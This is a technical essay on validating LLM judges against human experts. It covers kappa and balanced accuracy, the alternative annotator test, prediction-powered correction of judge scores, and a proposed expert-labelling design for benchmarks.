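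Some benchmarks now report agreement at several levels. *DV-World* (2026), which tests AI agents on data visualisation, compares its judge with people on rubric items, whole tasks and the ranking of models. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, adds the average size of the judge's error and a κ for pass-or-fail decisions. Both are needed because a judge that marks every essay two points too low can rank them perfectly and still fail many that should pass.

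### Items with more than one defensible label

The calculations so far assume that each item has one correct label. Suppose 100 answers include 40 clear passes, 40 clear fails and 20 that a reasonable expert could mark either way. The experts have to choose, and they pass all 20. Judge X gets every clear answer right but fails 12 of the 20 borderline ones, so its κ is 0.76. Judge Y passes all 20 borderline answers but gets six clear ones wrong, and its κ is 0.88. An evaluator who chooses by κ will pick Judge Y, even though Judge X disagreed with the experts only on answers that could reasonably be marked either way.

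*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) proposes asking raters for a response set, meaning every label they consider reasonable, instead of forcing them to choose one. The evaluator then compares how often humans and the judge accept each label. In tests on nine commercial models and eleven rating tasks, judges chosen this way performed up to 31 per cent better than those chosen by the standard method.

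The preprint *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* describes one case in which the standard choice was 34 per cent worse. Five models judged whether online comments were toxic. The human raters had chosen between "very toxic", "toxic" and a third option that combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Some raters who picked the third option might also have accepted "toxic", but the data do not show what share, so the team tried several values.

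Claude Sonnet 3.5 best matched the human majority, so standard validation would always choose it. If none of those raters would have accepted "toxic", it was also the best of the five at deciding which comments to block. If 30 per cent would have accepted it, Claude's blocking decisions matched the humans' on 55 per cent of comments, while Mistral Small's matched on 84 per cent. The 34 per cent is this gap divided by Mistral Small's 84 per cent.

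The size of the loss therefore depends on a number that nobody measured. Guerdan and colleagues support the figure of 30 per cent by pointing out that the values from two of the judges, Sonnet and Mistral Small, were 0.32 and 0.44. The values from the other three were between 0.04 and 0.11, and none of these figures comes from people. The models are also long out of date. The case shows that forced choices can hide which judge is better, but 34 per cent is not an estimate of how much evaluators usually lose.

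The practical advice does not depend on that figure. Adding a "could be either" option, with clear instructions for using it, preserves information that a forced choice discards. In the preprint's simulations, one rating per item with this option led to judges as good as those chosen with three forced ratings. A panel of two experts with limited time can therefore improve its ratings with little extra work.

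### Choosing among judges

Evaluators who test several judges on a validation set usually choose the one with the highest agreement. Collot and colleagues argue that this can pick the wrong judge when one label is rare. They recommend balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which ranks judges in the same order as J. In one of their examples, 83 of 1,000 responses break a safety rule. Judge A catches 76 per cent of the violations and clears 85 per cent of the safe responses, while Judge B catches 57 per cent and clears 92 per cent. Judge B scores higher on raw agreement and on κ (0.42 against 0.38, calculated from the published counts), but Judge A scores higher on J (0.61 against 0.49).

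Judge A preserves more of the true difference between two systems than Judge B, but it also raises many more false alarms, which make its totals noisier. Near this base rate, the two effects almost cancel, and the judges would be about equally good at detecting a small difference. Collot and colleagues therefore oversimplify when they call Judge A the correct choice. Judge A is better if missing violations has serious consequences, or if the systems break the rule much more often than those in the validation set. If they break it much less often, Judge B is slightly better at detecting a difference.

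A simulation of 100,000 cases, each with three judges and five systems, also supports the general argument. Balanced accuracy picked the judge that ranked the systems best in 75 per cent of cases, compared with 68 per cent for raw agreement. The simulation did not include κ, and it drew the judges' error rates at random from the full possible range, so many of the judges were far worse than any an evaluator would consider. On a balanced validation set, κ and J are equal, and the choice of measure makes no difference.

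Often the candidates are too close for any measure to separate. In *Judge's Verdict*, 27 of 54 judges reached the top tier, and the four most consistent had κ values between 0.804 and 0.813. Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) examined such near-ties more thoroughly in *DistressBench*, a benchmark that tests how models respond to people in crisis. Clinicians wrote criteria for each of its 718 conversations, and three LLM judges decide by majority whether a reply meets each criterion.

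The team chose the three models by trying all 455 possible panels of three from a pool of 15. Three clinicians labelled replies from 75 of the conversations, giving 2,908 judgements. The winning panel had an average κ of 0.732 with the individual clinicians, whose κ with one another averaged 0.640. Its lead over the second-place panel was 0.0011, with an interval from −0.008 to 0.010. When the team dropped one of the seven kinds of criteria, the one about reminders that the model is not a clinician, the winning panel fell to 14th place.

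Picking the best of 455 panels on the same labels should inflate κ, as picking the best of ten prompts does. The team measured this by repeating the selection with some conversations held out. κ on the held-out conversations was 0.721 to 0.726, so the inflation was about 0.01. It was small because the sample was large and the panels shared many judges and errors. A team with 100 labels and a handful of very different prompts should expect more inflation.

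The near-ties mattered little for the ranking. Rein and colleagues rescored all 25 tested models with the panel that had placed 308th, with a κ of 0.718, and shared no judges with the winning panel. The two rankings correlated at 0.996, the top five were identical, and no model moved by more than two places. But the second panel was stricter and scored models 0.045 lower on average, which is larger than the gap between many neighbouring models, so scores from the two panels do not belong on the same leaderboard.

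This result looks like the opposite of the one in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, where a new judge often produced a different ranking. Several differences could explain this. *DistressBench* uses specific written criteria instead of overall preference, combines three judges, and tests models whose scores range from 0.41 to 0.88. Both of its panels also agreed well with the clinicians. The choice of judge is likely to matter more when comparing a few similar systems on general quality.

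The winning panel also included Llama 4 Maverick, which ranked last of the 25 models at writing replies. Its own replies met only a fifth of the criteria for recognising that someone was in crisis, yet it could help judge whether other models' replies met them, working from a clinician's written description of what to look for.

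## Study designs that test replacement or correct the judge's errors

Even with an accurate κ, the evaluator still has to decide whether it is high enough. Some newer designs test a more definite claim, that the judge could replace one expert without making the panel worse. Others keep the experts' labels in the benchmark's final result and use the judge's verdicts to make that result more precise.

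### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure known as the alt-test. It needs at least three human raters, and they advise having 50 to 100 items labelled. With pass/fail or other categorical labels it works as follows:

1. Leave out one rater. For each item, count how many of the other raters gave the same label as the judge, and how many gave the same label as the left-out rater.
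2. Credit the item to whichever of the two matched more of the others. If they matched equally many, credit it to both.
3. Subtract the judge's share of credited items from the left-out rater's share. The result, d, is the judge's deficit.
4. Choose a margin, ε, for the deficit that the savings in time and money would justify. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
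5. Test whether the deficit is reliably smaller than the margin, using t = (d − ε) / (s/√n), where s is the standard deviation of the item-by-item differences and n is the number of items.
6. Repeat this for every rater and correct for running several tests. With three raters, sort the p-values from smallest to largest and compare them with 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. Find the last one that is within its limit, and count it and every smaller one as a win.
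7. Pass the judge if it wins against at least half of the raters.

For numerical scores, the distance from the other raters' scores replaces the count of matches.

With three experts and two labels, the test only requires counting how often each rater, judge or expert, disagrees with the other three. The judge loses an item only when all three experts disagree with the judge. It beats the left-out expert only when that expert disagrees with the judge and both colleagues. Every other item is a tie. Suppose the judge disagrees with all three experts on 8 of 100 answers, and experts A, B and C each disagree with the other three raters on 4, 5 and 12 answers, respectively.

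| Left-out expert | Judge's deficit | p with a margin of 0.2 | p with a margin of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | below 0.001 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.03 | below 0.001 | 0.03 |
| C | −0.04 | below 0.001 | 0.001 |

The judge wins all three comparisons and passes with a margin of 0.2. With a margin of 0.1 on the same labels, only the win against C still holds after the correction, so the judge fails.

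The margin of 0.2 is generous. If three experts agreed on all 100 answers and the judge contradicted them on 13, the judge would still pass the test, although its κ with each expert would be only about 0.74 with evenly split labels. It would also pass, with a κ of 0, if it approved every answer and the experts rejected ten. Calderon and colleagues recognise this weakness and offer a version of the test that gives rare labels more weight. They found a real example in SummEval, where experts gave 89 per cent of summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral 7B had the lowest correlation with the experts of the six models tested, but it passed the test for consistency because it also gave mostly top scores.

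The recommended margin is also largest for experts, because their time costs the most. That makes sense for a budget decision, but the order should be reversed for a medical or safety benchmark, because a larger margin tolerates more judge errors where they matter most.

### Why three raters, and what the test found

The test can run with two raters, but Calderon and colleagues advise against it because leaving out one expert leaves no consensus to compare with, only the other expert's labels. A judge that copied expert B exactly would beat expert A, and one win out of two is enough to pass, even if B's labels were poor.

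If only one expert is available, they suggest recruiting non-experts and testing whether the judge matches the expert better than the non-experts do. They acknowledge that a weak group would make the judge look better than it is, so the result depends heavily on how good the non-experts are.

Three raters are a minimum, and they may still share a background. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026), for example, the three raters were all graduate students in natural language processing. They labelled one set of 74 questions and another of 72.

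Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets with between 3 and 50 raters each. At least one of six models passed on eight datasets with a plain prompt. At least one also passed on a ninth, SummEval, when the prompt included four labelled examples. None passed on MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues had concluded from human votes that GPT-4 agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other.

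This failure does not prove that the models were worse than the experts, because a failed alt-test can also mean too little data. The MT-Bench sample had 120 items with about two expert labels each, so leaving out one expert usually left only one other to compare against. GPT-4o matched the majority label on 68 per cent of items, while pairs of experts agreed on 66 per cent. When it reasoned step by step, it won 40 per cent of its comparisons on average across random subsets, not far below the pass mark.

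Results also differed within datasets. On images of skin lesions, all the models tested passed for colour features but did poorly on asymmetry and irregular borders. A judge can therefore pass overall and still be unfit to assess a particular quality.

The advice to label 50 to 100 items comes from these experiments. With a margin of 0.2, the best model on most datasets began to pass before 100 items, and on half of them before 50. A margin of 0.1 typically required 100 to 150 items. These numbers show how much data a good judge needs to pass, but give little indication of how precisely the evaluator will know the judge's error rate.

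*AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to studies in which different people label different items. It repeatedly resamples the items, draws several human labels for each, and replaces one of them with the judge's. The judge passes if the mixed panels show about as much agreement as the all-human panels. About 100 items were often enough. Because no expert has to label every item, larger and more varied panels become practical.

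### Does a noisy panel make the test easier?

Calderon and colleagues warn that a judge is less likely to pass when the raters disagree a lot, because the comparisons become more variable. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, state the opposite, that the test becomes easier as the panel disagrees more. Calderon and colleagues' paper supports both views, since they also warn that evaluators could help a judge pass by choosing weak raters.

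A simple model shows when each is right. Suppose there are three experts and two labels, each expert is right with probability a, the judge is right with probability b, and all errors are independent. Subtracting the probability that the left-out expert stands alone from the probability that the judge does gives

expected deficit = (a − b)(2a − 1)

The first factor is the true gap in accuracy. The second shrinks towards zero as the experts approach guessing. When the labels are evenly split, it equals the square root of the κ between experts. The table applies this to a judge that is right 80 per cent of the time, with 100 items and a margin of 0.2.

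| Experts' accuracy | κ between experts | Expected deficit | Usual result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 0.88 | 0.16 | Fail |
| 90% | 0.64 | 0.08 | Pass |
| 80% | 0.36 | 0.00 | Pass |
| 70% | 0.16 | −0.04 | Pass |

The judge is the same in every row, and it passes more easily as the panel gets worse. If three experts and a judge all tossed coins, the judge would almost always pass with a margin of 0.2 and nearly half the time with a margin of 0.1. Dorm and Vesterbacka are therefore right about judges that are less accurate than good experts, and about the 0.2 margin they used.

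Calderon and colleagues are right about judges that are at least as accurate as the panel. If the judge and the experts are equally accurate, the expected deficit is zero at every noise level. Noise only adds variation, so the judge needs more items to pass. The effect is greatest when the margin is zero and the test has to show that the judge is better. If a judge is 5 points more accurate than its panel, showing this takes about eight times as many items when the experts are right 70 per cent of the time as when they are right 90 per cent.

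The main danger of the wide margin usually applied to experts is that a poor judge can pass when the panel is noisy. Calderon and colleagues recommend reporting agreement between the raters and using a margin of 0.1 or less when that agreement is low. Even 0.1 is too wide when the panel's ratings are close to random.

### The Redpine study and its preset floors

Dorm and Vesterbacka work for Redpine, a company that gives AI models access to scientific literature. They compared a model's answers to 179 biomedical questions when it could only search the web and when it could also use Redpine. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each answer stated, contradicted or did not address each claim on a list. Three experts with doctorates labelled some of the answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. All three labelled both answers to 22 randomly chosen questions, covering 154 claims.

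Dorm and Vesterbacka drew no conclusion about whether the judge was adequate, because the experts' agreement with each other fell below the minimums the two had set before the experts started. Krippendorff's alpha had to reach 0.80 on whether an answer stated a claim and 0.667 on the three-way label, but it reached only 0.53 and 0.49. The judge's own results looked good. It matched the expert majority on 90 per cent of the claims that had one, and beat all three experts on the alt-test. Its κ with individual experts averaged 0.59, compared with 0.48 between experts.

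This was the right decision, and it was credible because they had set the floors in advance. A company evaluating its own product could easily have emphasized the perfect alt-test result instead. The low agreement came mostly from particular subjects. Alpha was 0.75 for questions on sepsis but 0.23 for neuroimmunology and 0.20 for immunology, though the immunology figure comes from only 16 claims. A better panel or clearer instructions for those subjects might be enough to allow a verdict.

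### Scoring judges for human-likeness

*Judge's Verdict* compares judges with people in another way. Three raters scored each of 1,994 answers, and their average κ with one another was 0.801. The score for a judge is

z = (judge's average κ with the raters − human average κ) / spread of κ between human pairs

In the benchmark, a judge is "human-like" if z is between −1 and 1 and "super-consistent" if z is above 1. Of the 27 top-tier judges, 23 are human-like and 4 are super-consistent.

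The large sample makes each κ precise, but three raters form only three pairs, so the spread in the denominator is calculated from just three numbers. The more the pairs' κ values differ, the wider the range of judge κ values that count as human-like. If the three pairs had κ values of 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, a human-like judge would need a κ of at least 0.78. If they had 0.70, 0.80 and 0.90, a κ of 0.72 would be enough. The published scores also do not quite match the formula. A judge with a κ of 0.780 has a z of −0.04, which implies a human average of about 0.78, and judges with κ values as low as 0.753 count as human-like.

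A high score is ambiguous too, as the benchmark's makers acknowledge. If raters make independent slips and have a κ of 0.80 with each other, a judge that never erred would have a κ of about 0.89 with each of them and would be classed as super-consistent. A judge that follows the majority and ignores legitimate minority views might be classed the same way. The alt-test handles an excellent judge better because it never penalizes a judge for agreeing more closely with the group. But its result depends on a margin that someone has to choose, and both methods treat whatever the raters agree on as correct.

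### Keeping the experts' labels in the result

In most validations, the experts' labels serve only to approve the judge. The evaluator then discards them and reports the judge's scores alone. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses both. The judge labels everything, experts label a random sample, and the difference between them on that sample corrects the judge's overall result:

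corrected rate = judge's rate on all items + (experts' rate − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge passes 58 per cent of a benchmark's 5,000 answers. In a random sample of 100, it passes 54 and an expert passes 50. They disagree on six answers, of which the judge passes five and the expert one, so κ is 0.88. Subtracting the judge's pass rate in the sample from the expert's gives a correction of 50 − 54 = −4 points, which lowers the estimated pass rate for the whole benchmark from 58 to 54 per cent.

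| Estimate | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 58% | 57 to 59% |
| Expert's 100 labels alone | 50% | 40 to 60% |
| Both combined | 54% | 49 to 59% |

The judge's interval is narrow because it leaves out the judge's errors. The judge's marks suggest that the expert's 50 per cent is too low for the whole benchmark, because the sample contained weaker answers than average. The combined estimate adjusts for both problems. Unlike the earlier win-rate correction, it adds a difference instead of dividing by an estimated error rate, so a weak judge does not make it unstable.

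A refinement called PPI++ multiplies the judge's labels by a weight between 0 and 1, estimated from the data. A weight of 1 gives the formula above, and a weight of 0 uses only the experts' labels. With large samples, the resulting estimate is at least as precise as one based on the experts' labels alone, even if the judge is poor.

Arawjo gives a formula for how many expert labels the combined estimate is worth:

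effective labels = n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

Here n is the number of items labelled by experts, N is the total number of items and ρ is the correlation between judge and expert. When labels are evenly split, ρ is about equal to κ, so at a κ of 0.88, 100 expert labels in a benchmark of 5,000 are worth about 415. The exact interval for that κ runs from 0.75 to 0.96, so the true figure could be from about 220 to 1,000. This reading of 0.88 is more useful than "almost perfect" because it measures what the judge adds without suggesting that the judge can replace the experts.

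Arawjo argues that evaluators should correct the judge's scores no matter how high the agreement is. In the simulations mentioned earlier, the false-positive rate was still about 37 per cent with two labels, a κ of 0.81 and a strongly biased judge.

Arawjo averaged the scores that six LLM judges gave to 860 essays by students learning English. The essays covered four topics, and trained human raters' scores did not differ significantly between them (p = 0.47). The judges' average had a weighted κ of 0.66 with the human scores on a sample of 120 essays, yet the difference between topics was significant in the judges' scores (p = 0.0002). The judges had overrated essays on one topic by 0.15 points and underrated those on another by 0.06. After correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the analysis with 300 different samples of human labels, the corrected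 test found a significant difference 5 per cent of the time, which is the expected rate of false alarms.

### How many expert labels to collect

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses the same idea to plan studies. In the first stage, the judge rates every item. In the second, experts rate a random subset, drawn with sampling probabilities the evaluator has set. Because those probabilities are known, the estimate is valid even if the judge predicts the experts badly, although it will be less precise.

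Suppose a study would need n* expert labels if it had no judge. Rearranging Kim's formula gives the number it needs with one:

n = N / [1 + (N/n* − 1) / (1 − R²)]

R² is the squared correlation between judge and expert, usually estimated from a pilot. In Kim's example, n* is 200 and R² is 0.70. If the judge rates 2,000 items, 65 expert labels are enough. The number of expert labels needed cannot fall below n*(1 − R²), here 60, however many items the judge rates, so beyond a certain point only more expert labels or a better judge will help.

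Estimating a pass rate near 50 per cent to within 5 points takes about 400 expert labels without a judge. With 5,000 answers and a judge whose true κ is 0.88, it takes 97 expert labels. If the true κ is 0.75, the low end of the interval from a 100-item pilot, it takes 184. Kim warns that an optimistic pilot leads to too few expert labels and recommends planning with a conservatively low R².

Experts can also label more items where the judge is weak. Kim considers a benchmark split into two halves of 500 items, with an R² of 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The design that matches 200 expert labels with the fewest labels uses 94, of which 33 come from the first half and 61 from the second. Sampling both halves at the same rate would take about 101. The reduction is modest, reaching 13 per cent in Kim's most favourable case. Finding out where the judge fails is a stronger reason to divide the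 sample.

### What the correction cannot repair

These methods estimate what the experts would have said if they had labelled everything. If the experts are wrong, the correction moves the result towards their mistake. Suppose 60 per cent of answers are good and the judge recognises all of them, but the experts follow an outdated guideline and fail a sixth of the good ones. The correction will lower a correct 60 per cent to about 50 and attach a confidence interval to the lower figure. Kim states that the method assumes human ratings are the gold standard and does not deal with unreliable raters.

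The correction also cannot make two colleagues' labels representative of their profession, because its interval, like those around κ, does not account for the choice of experts. If each of the three Thai bar examiners had labeled the answers for a separate study, the disputed answers would have received far lower scores in examiner A's study than in B's or C's, yet all three corrected results would have been statistically sound. Drawing raters at random from a broad pool helps if the analysis also resamples the raters.

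The correction also applies only to averages, not individual verdicts, so a corrected win rate can be right even if the judge picked the wrong answer in many comparisons. That is acceptable when the goal is to rank systems, but it doesn't help a product that shows each user whichever answer the judge selected.

Small samples also make the correction unreliable. If judge and expert agree on all 30 labelled items, the correction is zero, as if the judge were perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items per system, with one small error in each direction, and disclosing them. Even when the correction is not zero, it can be imprecise. In the Redpine study, the judge's scores showed a 10.0-point increase in the share of required claims stated when Redpine was available (interval 5.8 to 14.2). The corrected estimate was 15.5 points (interval −1.9 to 33.0). The corrected interval is wide partly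 because the experts had labelled only two of the 88 questions on which the judge's scores showed no difference. Because it includes zero benefit, the study's headline figure still depends on a judge that the study declined to call adequate.

### A design for trusting judge selections

Norman and colleagues propose a Minimum Viable Validation Protocol with five requirements. Evaluators should report κ or alpha alongside raw agreement, show the judge each pair in both orders, and run it at least three times with stored responses switched off. They should test it on at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correct answers. If the judge's repeatability is above 0.95, they should also confirm that its position bias is below 0.10.

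These checks are cheap and can rule out bad candidates before anyone hires an expert. But an evaluator can run all five on public datasets, so they cannot show that a judge's choices match expert preference on a new benchmark. Position bias also matters when repeatability is low, and a limit of 0.10 would allow the first answer to win almost 60 per cent of the time.

The following design adds the missing evidence for a public benchmark that compares about ten systems. Its numbers are starting points, and the reasons for them matter more than the exact values.

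The panel should have eight experts who are qualified to do the work being judged and who come from different employers and training backgrounds. None should have written the benchmark, its rubric or the judge's prompt. If a third of the profession holds a different view of what makes a good answer, a panel of two has a 44 per cent chance of including nobody who holds it. The chance falls to 30 per cent with three experts and 4 per cent with eight. Researchers should keep the labels the experts give before any discussion.

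The study uses 250 comparisons drawn at random from those the benchmark will make, with one per question and some between closely matched systems. Three of the eight experts label each comparison, except for 20 that all eight label. Each expert also repeats ten without being told. This makes about 116 judgements per expert, or nearly ten hours of work at five minutes per judgement. Experts don't see the systems' names, the order is randomised, and they can answer "either could be better". The judge is tuned on a separate set of answers that leaves out one recent system.

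Three labels per item are enough if the experts agree reasonably well. If κ between experts is 0.6, the average of three labels has a reliability of 0.82 by the Spearman–Brown formula. If κ is 0.4, it takes six experts per item to reach 0.80, so a small pilot to estimate κ should come first.

A study can test how the judge handles rare, serious errors by adding a separate set of pairs in which one answer contains a planted error, such as a dangerous dose. The study should report these results separately, because including them would distort the overall agreement.

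**Decisions fixed in advance.** Before the experts start, the researchers should record the judge's exact version and prompt, the treatment of ties, the analysis, the margin for replacement, and the minimum expert agreement needed to draw a conclusion about the judge. For preferences, a minimum of 0.80 would rule out most useful benchmarks, since thoughtful experts often want different things. It makes more sense to set the minimum for the reliability of the panel's average.

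A margin of 0.1 is realistic with 250 comparisons. Under the model above, if experts are right 90 per cent of the time and the judge is exactly as good, the study needs about 120 items to give the judge a good chance of passing at a margin of 0.1, and about 480 at 0.05. Ties and uneven panels increase the number of items needed at both margins.

| Check | Result that counts against the judge |
|---|---|
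| Replacement | The judge fails the alt-test, or *AltRA-Test* if the experts label different items, with the preset margin |
| Answer order | More than 10 per cent of its verdicts reverse when the answers change places |
| Favouritism | Its errors favour one system by more than the gap to the next system in the ranking |
| New systems | It matches the experts at least 10 points less often on the system left out of tuning |
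| Serious faults | It prefers the answers with planted errors more often than a typical expert does |
| Final ranking | Correcting the win rates with the experts' labels changes the order of systems that the judge had clearly separated |

With ten systems, each appears in about 50 of the 250 comparisons. If the judge and the experts disagree on 6 per cent of them, the estimate of favouritism towards any one system is uncertain by about 7 points in either direction. The evaluator should collect more expert labels for systems separated by less than 7 points or report them as tied. To compare particular systems, Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels per system, on the same questions for each.

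The effort should match the cost of a wrong answer:

| Use of the judge | Expert evidence | How to use the judge's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between drafts during development | One or two experts, 50 to 100 items | Alone, with a check for large errors |
| Public ranking of systems | The full design above | With corrected win rates and intervals |
| Decisions about medical use or safety | The full design, plus new expert labels in every evaluation | To add precision to the experts' results, with experts reviewing every suspected serious fault |

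For a development team, a κ of 0.88 on 100 items may be enough, because a wrong choice does little harm and the team can reverse it after later tests. Kim also accepts replacing expert ratings with a judge's when the stakes are low and quality is well defined, but keeps experts as the standard for safety and mental health.

The evaluator also has to repeat part of the check. Rerunning the judge on the 250 labelled comparisons takes no expert time and can reveal whether the provider has changed the hosted model. For new systems, experts have to label new comparisons. If the judge normally disagrees with experts on 6 per cent of comparisons, a fresh sample of 30 would contain five or more disagreements only about 3 per cent of the time, compared with about three-quarters of the time if the disagreement rate had risen to 20 per cent.
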